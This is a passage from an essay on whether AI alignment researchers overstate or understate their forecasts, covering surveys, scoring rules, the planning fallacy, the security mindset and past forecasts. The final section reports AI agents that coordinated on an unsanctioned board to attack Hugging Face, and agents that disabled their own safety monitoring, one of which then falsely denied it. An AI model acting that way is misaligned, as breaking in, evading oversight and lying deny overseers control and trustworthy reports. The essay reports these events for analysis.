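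No alignment researcher is known to have admitted that their public forecast was gloomier than their private one. This is only weak evidence that researchers don't shade their forecasts this way, because exaggerating a danger is more embarrassing to admit than understating it. Admitting to understatement sounds modest or a bit timid, but a researcher who admits to exaggerating to impress colleagues is confessing to what critics accuse the field of.

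### Anonymous answers

An experiment could show whether researchers exaggerate their pessimism in public, which their own testimony can't settle. Survey organizers could tell a randomly chosen half of the participants that their forecasts will be published under their names, and promise the other half anonymity. If the named group is more pessimistic, at least some people are probably shading their forecasts. Random assignment makes the groups comparable without asking anyone twice, which would encourage people to repeat their first answer. The organizers would still have to check that people didn't drop out of the named group more often, and that the anonymous group believed the promise.

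Sample size could be a problem. If individual answers vary by about 25 points, a survey of 125 people, roughly the size of AE Studio's, would probably detect a gap of 15 points. If only a third of researchers shifted their answers by that much, the average gap would be 5 points, and detecting it reliably would take about 800 people. The test would also miss a bias that has shaped what people sincerely believe.

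### Scoring rules and bets

A scoring rule pays forecasters according to how close they come to the outcome, and is designed so that they expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe. One common rule, the Brier score, penalizes the squared gap between the forecast and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Suppose a researcher starts with $1,000 and loses $1,000 times that squared gap. A researcher who believes the chance of success is 40% expects to end up with $760 by saying so, but only $737.50 by saying 25%.

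Under the scoring rule, a researcher who halves their stated odds of success loses $22.50 ten years later, while a reputation for seriousness may help them get a job next month. Larger payments would help, but people care less about money they will receive decades from now, and the judges might still disagree about whether the agenda had succeeded. For p(doom), the rule rewards people for reporting less risk than they believe there is. Forecasts can be scored only if someone survives, so a forecast of 0% gets a perfect score whenever it is scored.

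Scoring works much better over many short-term questions. If events that researchers give a 25% chance happen 40% of the time, the gap will start to be too large to explain by luck after about 40 independent questions. That would reveal a pessimistic lean, though not whether it was deliberate.

A bet can test whether a researcher believes a single forecast before the outcome is known. Suppose a ticket costs $32 and pays $100 if the agenda succeeds by a certain date. Someone who believes there is a 25% chance of success should want to sell the ticket at that price, not buy it. Someone who says 25% but believes 40% should want to buy it, since they expect to make $8. The test works only if the stakes matter more to the researcher than looking consistent, and it helps if colleagues can't see who bought.

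Extinction is again a special case, because someone who bet on it could never collect. Some effective altruists have suggested asking very worried people whether they have taken out loans, since they might not expect to repay them in full. Kokotajlo said his family had put off repaying student debt for this reason, and that he had financed a car over as long a period as possible. Those choices suggest he means what he says. But Habryka replied that he knew of no loan that would let people benefit much from predicting doom, because they can't spend the money without losing the means to repay it. Pessimists may avoid borrowing heavily for this reason, even if they believe their own forecasts.

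### Asking people to predict their peers

Other methods don't require waiting for the outcome. In the Bayesian truth serum, devised by the economist Dražen Prelec, people give their own answer and predict how everyone else will answer. Answers score higher if they turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Since people tend to assume that others think as they do, they should expect their honest answer to be more common than the group predicts, and therefore to score well.

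Suppose 60% of researchers say that an agenda will probably succeed, but the group predicted that only 40% would say so. The optimistic answer earns a bonus because it was more common than predicted, and the pessimistic one earns a penalty because it was less common. This scoring gives researchers a reason to be honest if they care more about the score than about what colleagues will think, so it works best when answers are anonymous. Comparing the answers with the predictions also shows whether researchers misjudge each other's views, but not whether their honest answers are right.

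Rilling's method uses similar questions to improve the forecast itself. Each person gives an estimate and predicts the average of everyone else's estimates. The corrected forecast is three times the average estimate minus twice the average prediction.

For example, suppose the true chance of success is 50%, but everyone has read the same essays, which point to 30%. Half of the researchers have also run their own experiments, which on average point to 50%. If they give the two sources equal weight, they will say 40%, while the rest say 30%, for a simple average of 35%. The researchers with experiments realize that others know less, so they predict that the group's average will be 32.5%, while the rest predict 30%. The formula uses the gap between the actual and predicted averages to produce a forecast of 42.5%, which is still too low but closer to the truth than the simple average.

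Rilling tested the method on data from twelve experiments with known answers, about calories, grocery prices, biased coins, basketball games and general knowledge. It was more accurate than the simple average in all twelve. But participants had no obvious reason to shade their answers, and the formula could give badly wrong estimates if researchers shaded theirs.

Suppose the researchers all privately believe 40% but say 25% in public, and each believes the others' public figures. In an anonymous survey, their average estimate would be 40%, and their average prediction of each other's estimates would be 25%. The formula would give 70%, because it treats their ignorance of each other's views as a sign of private knowledge. In a survey with names attached, everyone might say 25% and predict 25%, and the formula would leave the estimate at 25%.

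### Dated milestones

Researchers can also forecast events that are soon enough to check. *Consider chilling out in 2028* proposes a date for testing the AI safety community's more general sense of doom. The writer guesses that in 2028 people will say that timelines were a little longer than they thought but that AGI is still just around the corner. A friend of the writer compared this to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever but actually loops.

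The writer admits not knowing how to define a world that looks "basically like it does today", so people could easily disagree about the result of the test. The test would also measure the accuracy of forecasts about when dangerous AI arrives, and those dates could be pushed back because of ordinary mistakes. A better milestone for time to success would be a result that a particular agenda needs, with an agreed test and a deadline.

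Researchers could then say how likely the agenda is to succeed if it reaches the milestone, and how likely if it doesn't. Suppose one gives a 60% chance of reaching it by 2028, a 45% chance of success by 2036 if that happens, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. These imply a 31% chance of success by 2036. If the same researcher has been saying 25% in public, colleagues can ask about the difference straight away. If the agenda reaches the milestone, they can check in 2028 whether the public forecast rises to 45%.

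## Whether pessimism corrects an optimism already present

Even if researchers state gloomier forecasts than they privately hold, the public could end up better informed, because the private forecasts may be too hopeful. A defender of pessimism can argue that researchers overrate their own plans, that a single overlooked flaw can be disastrous in alignment, and that a habit of expecting the worst helps to offset both problems. There is good evidence for the first claim and a reasonable case for the second. The third is weaker, because pessimism corrects an error only if it is about the same size as the error, and researchers are unlikely to be equally overconfident.

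### Why people overrate their own plans

People tend to believe their own project will go to plan even when they know most similar projects ran late, a tendency psychologists call the planning fallacy. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their nearly finished honors theses. On average the students expected to take 33.9 days but took 55.5, and fewer than a third finished by the date they had given. Those averages leave out four students who still hadn't handed in a thesis two semesters later, so the true average delay was longer.

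The students also estimated how long they would take if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. Their average answer was 48.6 days, a week less than they actually took.

In another of the experiments, 123 students predicted when they would finish a short computer assignment and wrote down what they were thinking. Almost all thought about how they would get it done. Only about 10% mentioned possible obstacles, and 9% mentioned their past experience. *Backward planning*, a paper on ways to reduce this tendency, reports that later researchers have found it in many personal, academic and work-related tasks.

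Alignment researchers probably plan in much the same way, but the size of the students' error isn't a good estimate of theirs. Thousands of students have finished a thesis, but nobody has aligned a superintelligence, and some agendas may never succeed.

The planning fallacy applies to people's own plans. When Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict how long other students would take to finish a task, the observers overestimated. Alignment researchers spend much of their time judging other people's agendas. If each of ten teams is too hopeful about its own agenda and too gloomy about the other nine, the field as a whole could be too pessimistic.

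Researchers could overrate their agendas even without the planning fallacy, because they work on the ones that look best to them. Suppose someone compares ten agendas, each with a true 20% chance of success, and misjudges each by a random amount, typically about 10 points. The ten estimates will be right on average, but the highest will be about 35%, and this person will join that agenda. If some agendas really are better than others, the highest estimate will still tend to be too high, though by less.

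If a hundred researchers honestly assess one agenda and the five most hopeful form a team, the team will probably be too optimistic. A researcher who knows this can privately lower their estimate before reporting it, which makes the forecast more accurate while they still say what they believe.

### OpenAI's four-year goal

OpenAI set the best-known deadline for alignment research in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), where it aimed to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike would lead the team, which was promised 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. As in Leike's current plan, an automated researcher would do much of the work. OpenAI called the goal incredibly ambitious and said success wasn't guaranteed, but it was optimistic.

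Leike explained Superalignment's four-year deadline in the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). He wanted a goal that was ambitious but felt achievable, and that would still be useful if AI improved very fast. So the deadline was based partly on how long he thought the work would take and partly on how soon the world might need it. Someone can set such a target while thinking they will probably miss it, although Leike did say that the problem seemed very tractable.

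He also said that after two years the team should know which techniques it would use to align the automated researcher, with mostly engineering left to do. After three years, it should have nearly finished building that researcher, provided AI models were capable enough by then. If they weren't, the project would take longer, but the problem would also be less urgent.

The team lasted about ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. Half a dozen sources told Kahn (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024) that the team never received anything close to the promised share and that managers routinely rejected its requests for more. One source said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year. OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply with its other research (*OpenAI's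 long-term safety team disbands*, Axios, 2024).

The team closed more than a year before its first milestone, and nobody had tried its plan with the resources it assumed. The same could have happened to a team working on an easy problem, so the closure doesn't show how hard alignment is.

When alignment teams lose their funding or leaders, that is some evidence about how long success will take. A plan that assumes steady support can fail because of a boardroom fight or a change in a company's priorities, and the students in Buehler and colleagues' experiment rarely mentioned obstacles of this sort. A forecast of when the field will solve alignment should allow for such disruptions, but an estimate of the technical difficulty shouldn't.

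### The security mindset

MIRI's best-known argument for expecting hidden flaws comes from computer security. In MIRI's fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a security professional explains why ordinary testing can't make a program secure. A program that accepts a kilobyte of input has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of those make it misbehave, random testing will practically never hit one, even at a billion inputs a second. But someone who understands the program and looks for such an input may find one.

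In the dialogue, "ordinary paranoia" means imagining attacks and blocking them. A programmer who worries that someone will steal a file of passwords might encrypt the file and hide the key. The security mindset is the habit of looking for assumptions that could be wrong and building a system that doesn't depend on them. A programmer with this habit would store only a scrambled version of each password. The system can check a login against the scrambled version but can't turn it back into the password, so it matters much less whether anyone reads the file.

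The dialogue suggests that alignment needs this habit even without a human attacker. Anything that searches hard for particular outcomes can find states the designers never considered, and a powerful AI would search very hard.

A common objection is that no attacker is present while developers train a model. If a security system blocks 99% of attacks, attackers will soon concentrate on the other 1%, whereas if a training method gives an AI good values 99% of the time, no one is there to exploit the other 1%. That difference is real, but if that 1% includes a very capable AI that wants to escape control, the developers will then have an attacker.

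*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues for caution without assuming an attacker. In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes, but developers can't safely release a dangerous AI to see whether it behaves. They must rely on indirect tests and judge how much the results mean. If they are too confident, they may release a misaligned system before anyone notices the mistake.

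Companies' evidence may also be weaker than it looks because their tests share assumptions. Suppose each of a company's ten tests has a 20% chance of being misleading. The chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million if the tests are independent, but at least 5% if they all depend on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false.

These arguments give good reasons to look hard for flaws, and to distrust a forecast from someone who hasn't. But a list of possible failures doesn't show how likely they are. Suppose two researchers agree on 40 independent ways a plan could fail, but one gives each a 1% chance and the other gives each a 5% chance. The first should conclude that the plan has about a 33% chance of failing, and the second about 87%.

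A long list can also miss things. One commenter on *An Explication of Alignment Optimism*, who admires MIRI's lists, noted that almost nobody had foreseen jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training.

*Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a sequel to MIRI's dialogue, shows why a security expert also needs accurate forecasts. If a project's odds of success are one to a million, good advice might improve them fivefold, but only to one to 200,000, and the expert in the dialogue would rather give up on it. The same improvement would raise a 15% chance of success to about 47%. Someone who understates a promising project's chances to seem serious could therefore persuade people to abandon one worth saving.

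The expert also guesses that building a new kind of system securely takes at least 50% longer or two years longer than building it carelessly, whichever is less. The estimate comes from a fictional character and is about software, but it shows a better way to make a plan more realistic. A researcher who expects extra checking to take two years can add that time to the schedule and explain why, and colleagues can then argue about the figure.

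### One correction for unequal errors

Suppose the evidence supports a 25% chance that each of two agendas will succeed within ten years. One researcher is overconfident and privately gives their agenda 40%. The other has judged the evidence correctly and privately gives theirs 25%. Both want to sound serious, so they halve their odds in public. The last column of the table assumes the same chance of success each year.

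| | Private forecast | Public forecast | Median time to success implied by the public forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overconfident researcher | 40% | 25% | 24 years |
| Accurate researcher | 25% | 14% | 45 years |

The norm has corrected the first forecast exactly but made the second wrong by adding about 21 years to a median that was right. The average of the two forecasts is slightly more accurate, at about 5 points too low instead of 7.5 points too high. But the overconfident researcher's agenda still looks much better to a funder, even though the two agendas are equally promising, because halving everyone's odds doesn't change their ranking.

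The result could easily be worse, because the people who take a norm of humility most seriously may be those who need it least. If the overconfident researcher ignores the norm and only the accurate one follows it, the public forecasts are 40% and 14%, and both are wrong.

Buehler and colleagues found something similar. Asking students to imagine the worst reduced their average underestimate from about 22 days to 7, but the typical size of the error, counting early and late finishes alike, stayed at about 23 days. In the experiment with the computer assignment, some students had to describe how their past experience applied to the new task before they predicted when they would finish. This almost eliminated the bias, but their predictions missed by about as much as everyone else's because some of them had become too pessimistic.

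Researchers differ in experience, temperament and employer, so they are probably not all too hopeful by the same amount. If they were, a uniform correction would work. Thomas Kwa considered roughly this possibility as one explanation for MIRI's gloom, in which everybody else has the "optimism dial" set too high.

Past results allow a more precise correction. *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes a method in which planners look at how similar projects turned out and compare the new project with them. In some versions, they also compare the predicted costs of past projects with the actual ones. Yudkowsky's essay *Planning Fallacy* recommends a simple version, in which people ask how long similar projects took and ignore whatever seems special about their own.

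Yudkowsky's advice to base estimates on similar past projects is meant for projects with close predecessors, and it is hard to know which projects are similar to aligning a superintelligence. The advice is more useful for smaller steps. If a team's last ten experiments each took twice as long as planned, it can double its estimate for the next one. A team that usually finishes on time can keep its estimate, so only overconfident researchers have to become more pessimistic.

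### Caution without a gloomier forecast

Pessimism is appealing partly because it seems irresponsible to sound hopeful when a mistake could kill everyone. But people can take precautions against a disaster they consider unlikely, as they do when they insure a house.

Leike described a situation like this on AXRP. A company has a capable model that is probably aligned, a few experts are still worried, and each week of delay costs a billion dollars. Suppose the company is 99% confident in the model, and releasing a misaligned one would cause a trillion dollars of damage. If another week of testing and repairs cuts the risk from 1% to 0.8%, it prevents $2 billion of expected damage and costs $1 billion. The company should wait, and it can do so without understating its confidence.

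Good design can make some forecasts unnecessary. In MIRI's dialogue, the author recalls discussing how to stop an AI from improving too much overnight while nobody was watching. The other person thought such rapid improvement unlikely. The author answered that the designer shouldn't have to guess. The system could stop and wait for approval after improving by a set amount, however fast that happened. People could agree to build that whether they expected slow progress or an explosion.

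The magazine Asterisk has made the same point about climate change, arguing that people don't need to know exactly how dangerous three or four degrees of warming would be before cutting emissions. One commenter on *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* wrote that people should be "jumping up and down and yelling" even if their p(doom) were 0.01%, since extinction would also prevent all future generations. Another replied that someone who cares mostly about the people around them might reasonably worry less about so small a risk than about driving. Both argued from the same small risk and disagreed about how much the future matters.

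Forecasts matter more when people have to choose between agendas or decide when to give up on one. An understated forecast can do harm in those decisions, especially if the listener also adds a safety margin. If a researcher believes an agenda has a 40% chance of success but halves the odds when reporting it, and a cautious funder halves them again, the funder ends up with an estimate of about 14%.

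A researcher who wants people to try harder can also give two honest forecasts, one with more effort and one without. Transformer reported that Ryan Greenblatt thinks the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% if governments cooperated and invested heavily in safety. Saying how much the risk depends on effort is a better argument for effort than a single exaggerated figure, which may lead people to think that nothing will help.

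### Climate scientists and the opposite norm

Climate scientists also make frightening forecasts. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that these scientists are biased towards understating the danger, although they are accused of exaggerating it for attention and funding. The paper argues that scientists value restraint and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a mild one, which it calls "erring on the side of least drama".

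One of their examples is sea level. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) predicted an average rise of less than 2 millimeters a year, but between 1993 and 2006 the sea rose by 3.3 millimeters a year. In its 2007 report, the panel predicted a rise of 0.18 to 0.59 meters by 2100, leaving out possible rapid changes in the polar ice sheets because it couldn't estimate them well. Soon afterwards, some scientists published estimates of up to two meters.

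Brysse and colleagues also describe how scientists learn such caution. In February 1992, NASA warned that a severe ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf. A spokesman said the agency wouldn't put out another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the hole over the Antarctic, told the researchers that for many scenarios scientists' best guesses had been worse than the figures in recent IPCC reports. Brysse and colleagues took Shanklin to mean that scientists had chosen milder figures to protect their credibility, which would be shading towards optimism rather than pessimism.

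The evidence for a general bias is mixed. The IPCC's first report predicted more warming than occurred, and its next three, taken together, were about right on temperature. Scientists reviewing a newspaper article for Science Feedback rejected its claim that their field had badly underestimated climate change. One of them, Alexis Berg, wrote that climate scientists had made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s. A forecast can also turn out too low because the science was incomplete, even if no one toned it down.

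Scientists don't automatically gain credibility by predicting disaster. A machine learning researcher who has absorbed science's usual norms against dramatic claims may be reluctant to say that AI could kill everyone, and perhaps equally reluctant to say that alignment will be easy. If these norms are strong, a norm of pessimism in the AI safety community could offset some understatement of the danger. The size of this effect depends on which researchers feel which pressure, and those who spend most of their time among other pessimists may feel little pressure to sound calm.

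### How the forecasts have turned out

Past forecasts could show whether pessimists have been too gloomy. But many of the best-known ones concern how fast AI improves rather than how hard alignment is.

In 2021 and 2022, Yudkowsky and Christiano bet on whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance above 16% and Christiano put it below 8%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. Someone who had trusted both men equally should now favor Yudkowsky's judgment on such questions by about two to one. That is a modest gain, since both had thought the result unlikely. It also gives no reason to trust Yudkowsky more than Christiano on whether alignment methods will work.

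Yudkowsky has also misjudged how hard some AI research was. In a debate with Christiano about alignment, he assumed that generative adversarial networks, an early method for creating images, could not have worked on the first try. Their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, says they did, within a day. This example at least concerns the difficulty of research, but it is weak evidence because it is a single case from outside alignment.

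The dispute over human values is more relevant. In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky imagined a machine that grants wishes without sharing its user's values. If you asked it to get your mother out of a burning building, it might blow up the building and throw her clear. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that MIRI had long considered it hard to give a computer a reliable account of what people want. GPT-4 could already judge most such cases sensibly, so Barnett thought MIRI should admit that this part of alignment was easier than it had expected.

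Yudkowsky and Bensinger replied that MIRI had always expected a smart AI to *understand* human values, and that the difficulty was making it care about them. Barnett answered that this missed the point, because developers already had, well before superintelligence, a usable account of human values that they could train other systems on. If MIRI once thought that such an account would be very hard to get, it should be somewhat more hopeful now, but GPT-4's answers to moral questions change little if its pessimism was always about motivation. Neither side had published a probability beforehand for what a model like GPT-4 could do, so they argued about what old essays had meant.

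The agent incidents of 2026 are relevant to both speed and difficulty. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and said that one of the agents then falsely denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

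The agents' skill at breaking in is evidence of how capable AI has become, but their willingness to do it is evidence about alignment and somewhat favors the pessimists. In January, Leike had written in *Alignment is not solved* that simple interventions were very effective, and that one kind of misbehavior had fallen to essentially zero in Anthropic's models. He also reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's best model on automated tests of alignment. The incidents suggest that good results on such tests may not carry over to large groups of agents working with little supervision. They don't show that the results were wrong, since other models may have been involved.

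Optimists can point out that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack seemed to be acting mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. That looks more like over-persistence on a task than the alien drives Yudkowsky and Soares warned of, and developers may be able to train it away. OpenAI suggested that over-persistence might explain the monitoring cases too, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

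Anthropic's work on automated alignment research is the most direct test of Leike's plan. He reported that by January 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing almost all of the team's research code. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers had said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. These productivity gains come mostly from more capable models, but they can still shorten the time alignment takes.

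In August, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents at Anthropic had reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is good evidence that some alignment problems are tractable once people can measure them, but weaker evidence about the problems that worry Bowkis and colleagues, where people can't reliably tell a good result from a bad one. Leike's own team spent much of 2025 on tasks of that kind and made little progress.

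*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could choose the better of two safety proposals in 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would do as well about one time in 25, and this was the highest score among several models. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. At least on this task, more capable models haven't yet shown better judgment.
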